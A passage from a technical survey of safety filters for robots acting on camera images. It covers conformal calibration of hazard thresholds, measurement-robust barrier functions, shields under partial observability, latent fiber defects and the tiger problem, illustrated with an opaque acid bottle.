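Spreading out the inputs does not limit the other two powers. An adversary who alters images after chance has drawn them can move many different images to the same point, so the images that reach the agent are no longer spread out. The adversary can also still choose the hidden state. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) states that only the distribution of the inputs has to be σ-smooth, and whatever else the adversary chooses along with the input is unrestricted. In Plaut and colleagues' model, this includes the payoffs, which the adversary can adapt to earlier rounds as long as local generalization holds.

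The condition would protect against a hidden state only if it covered the image and the contents together. If no combination of the two could become more than ten times as likely as it is in the storeroom, the risk of tilting would be at most 1%. A condition on images alone sets no such limit, because the adversary could fill every opaque bottle with acid even if lighting and camera angles varied so evenly that the bottles' images were as spread out as possible.

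## Guarantees about average risk, and what the average hides

A safety filter can have a proven limit on the share of hazards it misses if nobody chooses the hazards and future ones resemble recorded ones. Conformal calibration, which set the thresholds in the rice-pouring and maze tests, gives such a limit for any filter that assigns each proposed action a danger score. The proof does not assume smoothness or a model of the world. But the limit is an average over all hazards, so a filter can satisfy it and still miss every hazard of some rare kind.

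### Setting the threshold

The method has four steps:

1. Finish training the encoder and the score, then collect n hazards that played no part in the training. A hazard here is an action that led to a failure.
2. Score the n hazards and rank them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the acceptable miss rate δ, calculate δ(n + 1), and round down to a whole number k. The k-th lowest score is the threshold τ.
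4. Refuse every new action that scores τ or more.

In the maze test, Mootz and colleagues took one hazard from each of 598 episodes and set δ to 0.02. Rounding 0.02 × 599 = 11.98 down gives k = 11, so the threshold is the 11th lowest score.

Suppose a new hazard arrives. The filter accepts it only if it scores below the threshold, which puts it among the 11 lowest of 599 scores, its own included. If the new hazard is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that all orders of the 599 are equally likely, it has the same chance of landing at each rank. Its chance of being among the lowest 11 is then 11/599, or 1.84%. In general,

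P(accept | hazard) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ δ

and ties can only lower the probability.

The method needs k to be at least 1, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1. Limiting the miss rate to 2% requires at least 49 recorded hazards, and limiting it to 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, only a filter that refuses everything is certain to meet the limit.

The limit applies to hazards, not to all actions. This matters because 16.8% of the random actions in the maze were hazards, so a filter that was wrong about 2% of all actions could have missed 12% of the hazards.

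### Why a blind filter passes too

The proof holds whatever the score measures. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the threshold is near 0.02. The filter then accepts about 2% of hazards, as required, but it is useless because it also accepts only about 2% of safe actions. A more informative score lets the filter accept more safe actions, though the guarantee stays the same.

Mootz and colleagues calibrated the same kind of classifier at several levels. The table shows the share of safe actions that it refused, depending on what it could read:

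| Input to the classifier | δ = 0.2% | δ = 2% | δ = 10% | δ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and velocity only | 84.0% | 55.6% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Planner latent | 66.8% | 30.2% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Safety latent | 28.0% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Full state | 60.0% | 25.9% | 9.2% | 5.0% |

At 0.2%, the threshold is the lowest of the 598 scores, so a single hazard with a misleadingly low score determines how many safe actions the classifier rejects. At 20%, the planner latent does as well as the safety latent, although the planner latent contains little information about the block.

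### A low average with a blind spot

In the maze, the planner-latent filter missed 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block, so the block caused at most about 12% of the hazards. The walls caused the rest, and because they never move, the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict those collisions.

If one kind of hazard makes up a share w of all hazards, the calibration only guarantees that the filter misses at most δ/w of that kind. If δ is 2%, the filter could miss every hazard of a kind that makes up 2% of the total.

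If someone can name the kinds of hazard in advance, calibrating the filter separately for each kind makes the limit hold within each one, as Vovk (2012) proves in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. The filter can then use the lowest of the resulting thresholds, so it doesn't have to identify the kind of hazard. A 2% limit requires at least 49 recorded hazards of every kind, and this approach usually means refusing more safe actions.

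Stricter calibration can cover kinds of hazard that nobody has named. For the filter to miss at most 2% of any kind that makes up at least a tenth of the hazards, δ has to be 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%. In the maze, this raises the share of safe actions refused from 30.2% to 66.8% with the planner latent, and from 16.1% to 28.0% with the safety latent. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves that essentially nothing better is possible if the guarantee must cover every group of that size without assumptions about the data. The theorem is about the width of predicted ranges, such as a range for how far a patient's blood pressure will fall, but the same difficulty applies here.

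The limit is also an average over the calibration sets that one might have drawn, while a robot uses only one threshold. For independent examples, Vovk shows that

P(true miss rate > E) ≤ P(at most k − 1 heads in n tosses)

for a coin that lands heads with probability E. The two sides are equal if scores vary continuously. With 598 hazards and k = 11, there is then a 35% chance that the filter's true miss rate is above 2%. Kim and colleagues had 50 recorded spills and a 12% limit in the rice-pouring test, which gives a 44% chance of exceeding the limit and about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 20%. A slightly stricter threshold solves this problem. With 598 hazards, using the 7th lowest score instead of the 11th reduces the chance of exceeding 2% to less than 5%.

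### Coverage for each observation

Ideally, the limit would hold separately for every observation, because a good average can hide consistent errors in one group. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but always wrong for those under 25. But Vovk proves that no method can give a useful guarantee for each observation without further assumptions.

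The reason is that finite data can't rule out an exception. Suppose an action is safe at image x in one world, and a filter calibrated there would accept it more than 2% of the time. A second world differs only in a tiny region around x, where the same action is a hazard. If one image in a million falls in that region, the chance that 598 recorded examples all miss it is above 99.9%. The filter then has the same data in both worlds, so it accepts the hazard about as often as it accepted the safe action. The region can be arbitrarily small. A filter that misses at most 2% of hazards at every observation, in every possible world, must therefore refuse the action at least 98% of the time at almost every image, even where it is safe, as the filter with random scores already does.

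The theorem makes an exception for observations that recur exactly. If a program sees the same menu thousands of times, someone can record what happened each time. But camera images with thousands of pixel values practically never repeat.

The theorem would also not apply if we assumed that risk varies smoothly with the observation, because that rules out the tiny dangerous region. But that assumption is false when near-identical images have very different risks. Estimating the average risk at each observation is also difficult, because that average is a conditional mean, and *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for conditional means.

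A bound on the average error rate also limits how many observations can have a high error rate. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves that if the average error rate is at most α, then for any β the error rate is at most α/β on at least a share 1 − β of inputs. With α at 2% and β at 10%, the error rate is at most 20% on at least 90% of inputs. For the worst 2% of inputs, the bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit their error rate.

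A second bound is tighter if the error rate varies little between inputs. Colombo estimates this variation by averaging the errors of each input's nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10 photos, with α at 5%, the estimated variance is 0.007. Ignoring estimation error, this lowers the upper limit on the error rate for 90% of images from 50% to 30%. But the estimate is least reliable for near-identical observations with very different risks, because averaging over neighbours would hide the differences.

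### One observation, many states

Aliasing is a separate obstacle that would remain even with unlimited data for every image. In the storeroom where one bottle in 1,000 holds acid, all the bottles produce the same image. The prediction "tilting is safe" has 99.9% coverage at that image, but it is wrong every time the bottle holds acid.

Requiring the filter to refuse 98% of the hazardous tilts at this image would protect against acid, but the two-state limit means it would also refuse 98% of the tilts with empty bottles.

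### When new hazards differ from recorded ones

The ranking argument fails if new hazards tend to score lower than the recorded ones. A different mix of hazards is enough to cause this. For example, if the block caused every hazard in a maze, and those hazards resembled the block hazards in the test, the planner-latent filter would miss about 15% of them at the same threshold.

A planner can have the same effect, because it searches for actions that look good in its world model. If the planner and the filter use the same latent, their errors are likely to coincide. An adversary can deliberately pick hazards that score just below the threshold.

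A changed environment may also contain hazards that the training data lacked. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that latent safety filters can confidently classify such situations as safe. Even the filter's own interventions change the data by leading the robot into situations it would not otherwise have reached.

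### Correcting for a hidden variable

*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* addresses misleading recordings, such as those of a person who knows which bottles hold acid and tilts only the others. One version of its method uses a *mediator*, a recorded quantity through which the action has its whole effect and which the hidden variable does not influence directly. The probability that action u is safe is then

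Σ P(m | u) · Σ P(u′) · P(safe | u′, m)

where the first sum is over the values m of the mediator and the second is over the actions u′ that the person took.

Suppose half of the bottles are full. The person orders a tilt for every empty bottle and a set-down for every full one, but in 5% of the set-downs the gripper slips and the full bottle tilts anyway. The mediator is whether the bottle actually tilted. In the recordings, every ordered tilt was safe and every accidental tilt spilled something. The person gave each order half the time, so the formula correctly gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50% as the probability that tilting is safe. If the gripper never slipped, there would be no data for the second term, and the formula could not be used.

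The certificate then uses the probability of staying safe until the end of the run if a fixed reference policy takes over after the next action. It permits an action only if this probability is at least the reference policy's own average. The best action always passes this test, so the controller always has a permitted action, and the expected probability of staying safe never falls below its starting value.

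In a ten-step driving simulation with a hidden variable for how slippery the road was, the new controller kept the risk of breaking a speed limit within the 20% tolerance, but a standard controller that relied on the recorded frequencies did not. The simulation gave the new controller an unbiased estimate of the probabilities, so it did not test how well one can learn them.

The guarantee still averages over the hidden variable. In the storeroom, a reference policy that always tilts would meet a tolerance of 1%. The method also assumes that the hidden variable is independent of the past given the visible state. The contents of a bottle violate this assumption because they stay the same from one step to the next.

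### Covering a whole plan

A limit on each check does not directly limit the risk of a plan with many steps. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, address this by calibrating the prediction errors of a world model. They draw a region around each predicted latent that is large enough to contain the real one with probability 1 − δ/T, where T is the number of steps. The probability that any of the T regions misses the real latent is then at most δ. For 15 steps and a total failure probability of 10%, each step may fail with probability 0.67%, which requires at least 149 recorded transitions.

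The planner computes how these errors would spread and how the robot's corrections would contain them, which gives a tube of possible latents around the plan. The whole tube must stay inside a region that a calibrated classifier labels safe, and close to the calibration data.

Nath and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, with about 35 runs per task. When a robot had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm, it obeyed the limit in 94% of runs, compared with 31% for a similar planner that ignored prediction errors. When two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, 100% of runs were safe, compared with 69% for the similar planner and 37% for an earlier latent safety filter. These are large improvements, but 35 safe runs out of 35 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%.

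The theorem assumes that the prediction errors during planned movements are exchangeable with the recorded ones, which a planner tends to violate. Nath and colleagues try to make this assumption plausible by recording varied, randomised runs and keeping the planner near the data. The theorem guarantees only that the latent stays in the tube. Whether the robot is physically safe there depends on the classifier, which cannot separate states that share a latent.

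*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) converts the predictions into physical motion before checking them for safety. Its guarantee covers a plan that the robot carries out without replanning, but many robots replan after every few images.

### Adapting to observed errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, let the filter adjust its radius while the robot is acting. After each step, the filter compares the latent that the world model predicted with the latent computed from the new image. If the error exceeds the current radius, the filter tends to use a larger one from then on. It then searches all latents within the radius of the next prediction and judges the proposed action by the worst safety value it finds.

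The basic version of this adjustment has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary has chosen. Over T steps, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius differs from a target α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

where λ controls how fast the filter adapts. In their simulated robot-arm test, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05, so the difference is at most 17/T. Over 100 steps, the error could exceed the radius on up to 37% of them. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius so that the filter does not become too cautious. This raises the limit to 47% and makes it hold with a probability of only 95%, provided that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs.

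The guarantee covers prediction errors, not accidents, and the errors could all fall on the steps where they are most dangerous. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

It nevertheless worked well in their tests. In one, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that the car hit when using the other filters. One of those filters, from Seo and colleagues, compares the predictions of several networks, but the networks all made the same wrong prediction. In another test, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato towards a bin, and the filters had to stop throws that would miss. When the images reached the world model late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures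 as the new one.

In these tests, prediction errors became visible before the failure. But with an opaque bottle, the predicted and observed images can match exactly until the acid starts to pour, so nothing triggers the filter to become more cautious.

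## Guarantees that hold for every state the observation allows

A filter that becomes cautious only after a visible error will tilt the opaque bottle. A stricter rule avoids this by certifying an action only if it is safe in every state that is compatible with what the robot has observed. If B is the set of states that are still possible, then

action a is certified for B if r(s, a) = 0 for every state s in B

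For the opaque bottle, B includes the state where the bottle is full of acid, so the rule forbids the tilt however rare acid is. The rule doesn't require similar images to have similar risks, but like any worst-case rule, it works only if B contains the true state. It must also account for later steps, because an action can be harmless in itself and still leave the agent without a safe next action.

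### Margins for bounded sensor error

The set B is simplest when a sensor's error has a fixed limit. If a position reading can be wrong by up to 0.4 m, B contains every position within 0.4 m of the reading.

Control engineers often describe safety with a *control barrier function* h, which is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive in safe ones. The controller may choose only commands for which

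rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. For example, suppose a cart must not cross a line at x = 2 m and can set its speed v directly. With h = 2 − x and α = 1 per second, the condition is v ≤ 2 − x. The cart may drive at 1 m/s when it is 1 m from the line, but only at 0.1 m/s when it is 0.1 m away.

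Now suppose the position reading is 0.4 m too low. When the cart reaches the line, the reading is 1.6 m, so the condition still allows it to drive on at 0.4 m/s. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prevent this by adding a margin. If the estimated state x̂ is never wrong by more than ε, the command u has to satisfy

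rate of change of h at x̂ − ε · (L₁ + L₂ · |u|) ≥ −α · h(x̂)

The Lipschitz constant L₁ limits how much the system's own motion and the allowance α · h can vary with the state, and the Lipschitz constant L₂ does the same for the effect of the command. Strong commands need a larger margin because their effects can differ more between the possible states. For the cart, L₁ is 1 and L₂ is 0, so the condition becomes v ≤ 2 − x̂ − 0.4. The cart stops at a reading of 1.6 m, when its true position is between 1.2 m and 2 m, so the guarantee can leave up to 0.8 m of usable track unused.

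Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested such a margin on a real Segway that estimated its position with a camera. The Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a line it was not allowed to cross, with ε set to 0.4 m. With an ordinary barrier filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the Segway itself crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the margin, both stayed behind the line.

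The Lipschitz constants in this method describe how the system moves, so the risk does not have to change gradually from one image to the next. But the error limit ε has to hold at every state in the safe region, whereas tests of learned models usually report average errors. Dean and colleagues model the error at a state x as

error at x ≤ L · γ + σ / √(number of training examples within γ of x)

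where L and σ depend on the learning method and the noise in the data. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.15 if there are 100 examples nearby and 0.6 if there is only one. A rarely visited corner of the safe region can therefore determine ε for the whole system. In their simulation, a camera model trained on 800 images estimated a Segway's position and tilt. They set ε to 0.2, and the Segway stayed safe with the margin but not without it. The largest error in the run with the margin was 0.201, so strictly speaking the theorem did not cover that run.

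Dean and colleagues also assume that each measurement determines the state uniquely, which rules out aliasing. The opaque bottle violates this assumption. For the bottle with a transparent strip, a function from images to contents exists, but it is so steep that a slight error in the image can change the inferred contents from "full" to "empty".

### When the possible states need opposite actions

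One can drop the uniqueness assumption and let B contain states that are far apart, but then there may be no command that is safe in all of them. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, give an example in which a position x drifts away from 0 at a speed equal to x, and the command u adds to that speed. Positions from −1 to 1 are safe. With h = 1 − x² and α = 1, the barrier condition is

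2 · x · u ≤ 1 − 3x²

The command u must be −1 or lower at the right edge, where x is 1, and 1 or higher at the left edge. If the sensor reads 0 and may be wrong by up to 0.5, every command between −0.25 and 0.25 satisfies the condition for all possible positions. If the error can exceed 1/√3 (about 0.58), no command satisfies the condition for all of them.

In another example from Nanayakkara and colleagues, a controller met the condition whenever it could but still drove the system to states where no command met it. They therefore keep the system in a smaller region, where all the states an observation allows require a push in the same direction. This works, for example, for a large class of systems whose safe states surround a convex unsafe region, because the controller can choose one side of that region and keep pushing away from it. Their theorems don't cover the example with two edges,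 where a push away from one edge is a push towards the other.

### Shields

If the states form a finite list, a computer can work out in advance which actions to forbid. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, do this for agents that learn by trial and error. Their *shield* keeps track of the set B of possible states. After action a and observation o, the new set is

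B′ = { s′ : a can lead from some state in B to s′, and s′ can produce o }

A set is *winning* if some strategy is certain to avoid catastrophe from every state in it. (Carr and colleagues also require the strategy to reach a goal with probability 1, so that the agent doesn't get stuck.) The shield allows an action only if every set B′ that could result from it is winning.

Suppose a robot is on a row of squares numbered 1 to 5, with pits at 0 and 6. It cannot see its position or stand still. It can go one square left or right, or jump, which moves it one square in an unpredictable direction. It knows only that it is on square 2, 3 or 4.

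| Action | New set of possible squares | Can it surely avoid the pits from there? | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3, 4, 5 | Yes, by alternating left and right | Allows |
| Left | 1, 2, 3 | Yes, by alternating right and left | Allows |
| Jump | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | No | Forbids |

The jump cannot take the robot into a pit, and each of the five squares would be safe if the robot knew which one it was on. But after the jump, going left is fatal from square 1, going right is fatal from square 5, and jumping again could be fatal from either.

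A sensor that signals on square 5 would make the jump permissible. If the robot gets a signal after jumping, it goes left. If it gets no signal, it is on one of squares 1 to 4 and can safely go right. That move takes it either to square 5, where it gets a signal, or to square 2, 3 or 4, where it doesn't.

Building a shield of this kind requires only a model of which moves and observations are possible. If the model includes moves that never happen, a shield that only has to avoid catastrophe remains valid, though it may be stricter than necessary. The guarantee is lost if the model omits a move that can happen.

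Carr and colleagues tested shields on six tasks in which an agent moves around a grid, such as avoiding other robots or crossing the grid without running out of fuel. The table shows how many times a standard learning algorithm broke the safety rule over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the tasks. Each episode can contain at most one violation.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
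|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving an agent the set of possible states as an extra input is not enough to keep it safe. In one task, an agent with this input but no shield went south because that move had the highest estimated value, averaged over the possible squares. South was a good move from some of those squares but led towards an obstacle from others, and the agent crashed. A shield would have checked the move from every possible square.

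Shields can also help an agent learn by keeping it from wasting episodes on crashes. In the same task, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. In the refuelling task, however, agents without a shield did better when episodes were very short. They often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank, while agents with a shield had to turn back and recharge.

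The number of possible sets of states could be an obstacle, since a model with n states has 2^n − 1 of them, or about 137 billion for the smallest of the six tasks, which has 37 states. In the worst case, the time needed to compute a shield grows exponentially with the size of the model. In practice, the solver Carr and colleagues used took 2 seconds for this task and 167 seconds for the largest, which had 5,976 states. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, split a model into parts, compute a shield for each and connect them. They report that agents stay safe in environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle. These environments are still grids with a known list of states, and nobody has such a list for everything a camera image could show.

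### A latent model that is exact and always looks safe

Many robots that work from images use a learned latent instead of a list of states. A certificate on the latent must then hold for every state on the latent's fiber. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues ask when such a certificate can exist, using the system with two coordinates in which the latent z is x₁ and the encoder drops x₂. The coordinates change as follows:

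rate of change of x₁ = u + c · x₂

rate of change of x₂ = b · x₁ − a · x₂

True safety is h = (1 − x₁) − ℓ · x₂, where ℓ is positive.

Suppose c = 0, so x₂ never affects the latent, a = −1, so x₂ grows by itself, and ℓ = 1. The robot starts at x₁ = 0 and does nothing. The latent model correctly predicts that z changes at rate u, so its error is 0. The latent barrier 1 − z stays at 1 and satisfies the barrier condition.

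As the earlier example with this system showed, the latents and commands are the same whether x₂ starts at 0 or at 0.01, so no monitor that reads only these can detect a failure. The true h stays at 1 in the first run, but in the second it is 1 − 0.01 · e^t, which is about −219 after ten seconds. No other function of the latent can serve as a certificate either, because its value would have to stay at or below the true h in both runs, and h falls without limit in the second while the latent stays the same.

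The impossibility requires that the hidden quantity x₂ leaves no trace in the latent, that it grows, and that safety falls without limit as it grows. If x₂ does affect the latent, one can calculate it as x₂ = (rate of change of z − u)/c. When the effect is weak, this calculation is sensitive to measurement error. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate of change becomes an error of 1 in x₂. If the harm from x₂ levels off, a cautious certificate is possible. For example, if x₂ can never lower h by more than 0.5, keeping x₁ at or below 0.5 guarantees safety without any knowledge of x₂.

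### The fiber defect

To measure how much safety varies among the states that share a latent, Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state s_z on each fiber. The *fiber defect* is the largest drop in safety from the reference state to any other state on the fiber that the system can reach:

D(z) = largest value of h(s_z) − h(s), over the reachable states s on the fiber of z

Let φ be a barrier on the latent whose value is never higher than the true safety of the reference state. If φ satisfies the barrier condition in the latent model and the system starts where φ ≥ −σ, then at all later times

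h ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(σ + D)

where the last D is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The term σ covers errors in the latent model. It equals L · γ/α, where L is the steepness of φ, γ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent, and α is the constant from the barrier condition. Since −(σ + D) is usually negative, the bound limits how unsafe the system can become but does not yet keep it safe. For that, a designer has to build the margin σ + D into the barrier and check that the stricter barrier still satisfies the condition.

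Whether D is finite depends on how the hidden quantity moves. In their numerical example, x₁ stays at 0.5, ℓ is 0.5, b is 1, and x₂ starts somewhere between −0.5 and 0.8. If a is positive, x₂ approaches 0.5/a. If we take x₂ = 0 as the reference, the latent barrier has the value 0.5 in every row:

| a | Largest x₂ | Fiber defect D | Guaranteed safety, 0.5 − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
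| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 5 | −4.5 |
| 0 or below | no limit | infinite | none |

When a is positive, differences in x₂ shrink over time, so all reachable states on a fiber stay within a band of limited width, which a finite margin can cover. The slower the differences shrink, the wider the band can become. When a is negative, any initial difference eventually exceeds any margin. For linear systems, apart from borderline cases, a finite margin exists if true safety does not depend on any quantity that is both invisible in the latent and growing. Engineers can test this condition before training anything.

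Mootz and colleagues also studied a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. If the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change, the latent contains no information about the cart's position. In two runs with the same latents throughout, the cart left the track at one end after 9 seconds in the first and at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds in the second.

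They then trained 60 encoders to compress the four state variables into two numbers. Half were also trained to keep the cart's position recoverable from those two numbers. Safety was 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at the ends.

| Result | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to keep the position |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stayed on the track | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Average error of the latent model | 0.96 | 1.29 |
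| Average model-error margin σ | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Bound leaves a usable region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Choosing encoders by the latent model's error would have favoured the wrong ones, because the error was slightly larger for encoders that kept the position. For a typical plain encoder, σ and the defect add up to about 1, as much as the safety score at the centre of the track, so the bound certifies nothing. For a typical encoder that kept the position, they add up to about 0.38, so the bound can certify at most about 1.2 m on each side of the centre.

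Almost all the plain encoders still kept the cart on the track, so the lack of a certificate does not mean that a controller is unsafe. The count of 29 also depends on setting α to 4. With α at 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders had a usable region. Mootz and colleagues estimated the defects from sampled runs, so their results diagnose encoders but do not certify them. The encoders also received the true state, which a robot working from images would not have.

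### What a safe default makes possible

The rule is very restrictive when dangerous states are hard to rule out. One unsafe state on a fiber removes the whole fiber from the certified region, however many safe states the fiber contains. If every observation could come from a state in which the intended action is catastrophic, the rule never certifies that action. With simple labels of "safe" and "hazard", the fiber defect is 1 if any fiber contains both, so it can't rank encoders. Mootz and colleagues therefore count the overlap of safe and hazardous transitions instead.

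What happens next depends on whether there is a *safe default*, an action or policy that is safe in every possible state. Setting the bottle down is one, so the robot in the storeroom with 1,000 bottles can follow the rule without ever hurting anyone, but it will leave all 999 empty bottles untilted. If the robot on the row of squares could stand still, every set of squares would be winning. It couldn't, so it had no certified action left after jumping without a sensor.

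A default must also stay safe after the first step. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues call a state recoverable if the backup policy avoids failure from there and brings the system to a set of states where it can remain safely. They prove that refusing an action and applying the backup keeps a recoverable system recoverable. Without such a backup, refusing an action gives no protection. A Segway falls over if nothing controls it, so Cosner and colleagues use a backup controller that keeps it balanced. Their filter requires that, over the next second, this controller could take over, keep the Segway from crossing the line, and bring it to a state the controller can handle.

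The default has to be safe in the unlikely states too, which pulling over was not for the Cruise taxi in San Francisco.

### Accepting the verdict or excluding states

When the rule certifies nothing useful, one can either rely on the default or shrink B by assuming that some states do not occur. Every method described here makes some assumption of this kind. Dean and colleagues exclude sensor errors above ε, shields exclude moves missing from the model, and the fiber defect covers only states that the system can reach. The dispute is about whether to exclude states that the model allows but that seem very unlikely.

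Scarbro and Mangal (2026) argue in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that shields based only on what is possible may be too conservative to use with neural networks. A network that interprets images can occasionally mistake almost any state for another, so its output rules out very little. Scarbro and Mangal instead use labelled data to estimate a range for how often each state produces each output. Their shield allows an action only if, for every set of rates within these ranges, the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability.

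Suppose half of the bottles are full, and a classifier that always recognises empty bottles has labelled none of 200 images of full bottles as empty. With 95% confidence, it labels at most 1.5% of full bottles as empty. When it reports "empty", the probability that the bottle is full is then at most 0.0075/(0.0075 + 0.5), or about 1.5%. A shield that requires 98% certainty allows the tilt, while one that requires 99% blocks it. Carr and colleagues' shield blocks it at any error rate above zero.

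Unlike the conformal thresholds described earlier, the error rates in this approach remain valid when a new planner visits dangerous states more often, because the approach estimates them separately for each state. They can still become wrong if the lighting or the camera changes. The version with a proven guarantee is too slow for the largest models that Scarbro and Mangal tested, and the faster version has no such proof.

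If a proof excludes unlikely states, it no longer applies when one of them occurs, and the agent gets no warning if that state shares an observation with the states the proof covers. Keeping the unlikely states can make the system too cautious to be useful, and its operators may then switch the protection off. Carr and colleagues suggest phasing out an overly strict shield when violations are unfortunate but not critical for safety. Their gradual removal still led to 27 violations during learning, which would be unacceptable if each one were a catastrophe.

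The evidence needed to exclude a state grows with the harm it could cause. Suppose the default loses 1 unit of work per bottle, and pouring acid on someone's hand does harm equal to a million units. Excluding acid is then better on average only if fewer than about one bottle in a million contains it. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would require opening about three million bottles drawn from the same supply and finding no acid. Few developers will have that much evidence about a rare catastrophe, so accepting the verdict is usually better when there is a safe default that loses little work. Excluding states is easier to defend when something physical keeps them out, such as a lock on the acid cabinet, or when the default is itself dangerous.

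## Telling situations apart by looking again or by asking

Setting every bottle down keeps the storeroom robot safe, but it leaves 999 empty bottles untilted. To tilt any of them without taking more risk, the robot needs information that one camera image does not contain. It can look again, which helps if later observations add evidence, or ask someone who knows more.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use a simple example to show when looking again is worthwhile. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, and either door is equally likely to hide the tiger. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point. It then hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side the other 15%.

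If the agent acts on a single sound, its expected reward from opening the other door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A belief combines all the sounds so far. By Bayes' rule, each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. Only the difference between the two counts matters. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door has an expected value of

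10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

This is positive when p is above about 91%. The table also shows the result if the tiger costs 10,000.

| Extra sounds from one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Value of opening the other door, tiger costs 100 | Value of opening the other door, tiger costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | −4,995 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | −1,492 |
| 2 | 96.98% | 6.7 | −292 |
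| 3 | 99.45% | 9.4 | −45 |
| 4 | 99.90% | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 9.98 | 8.3 |

With the original penalty, opening a door has a positive expected value only after two agreeing sounds. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best long-run policy is to listen until one side has been heard two more times than the other, which takes about 2.7 sounds on average. If hearing is right only 65% of the time, the lead has to be five, which takes about 15 sounds on average.

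When the penalty for meeting the tiger is 10,000, opening a door has a positive expected value only after at least four agreeing sounds, and listening a fifth time would still be worth the penalty for listening. Raising the tiger penalty from 100 to 10,000 therefore only doubles the number of agreeing sounds needed, from two to four, because each one divides the odds of a mistake by 5.7. Even a penalty of a million requires only seven.

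The agent can have a positive expected value and still be unsafe. With a lead of two, it opens the tiger's door 3% of the time. Over 100 games, with the tiger placed behind a random door each time, it has a 95% chance of meeting the tiger at least once. With a lead of four, that chance falls to 9%. A worst-case rule would never let the agent open a door, because any series of sounds could be wrong.

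### Smooth in belief, steep in pixels

The average risk of action a at belief b is r(b, a) = Σ b(s) · r(s, a). Each r(s, a) is between 0 and 1, so any two beliefs b and b′ satisfy

|r(b, a) − r(b′, a)| ≤ TV(b, b′)

where TV is the total variation distance between the beliefs. This is a Lipschitz condition with L = 1, and it holds for every action in every problem. In the tiger problem, a change of one percentage point in the belief changes the expected value of opening a door by 1.1. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the value of any fixed plan, however long, is also a linear function of the belief.

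Nearly identical images can come from situations with very different risks. An image of an empty bottle may be almost the same as one of a bottle full of acid, with only a faint line showing the liquid, but an agent with a good model of its camera will be nearly certain which bottle is empty and which is full. The small difference between the images produces a large difference in the agent's beliefs, and someone still has to build a model that infers those beliefs correctly.

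Beliefs could serve as the embedding that the mentor algorithm needs. With two states, a belief is a single number, and if the mentor always takes the best action for the belief, local generalization holds with a constant of 2. The input then has one dimension instead of the 12,288 of a small colour image. But a belief over a million possible states has 999,999 dimensions, so using beliefs makes the algorithm practical only when there are few possible states.

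### When more observations do not help

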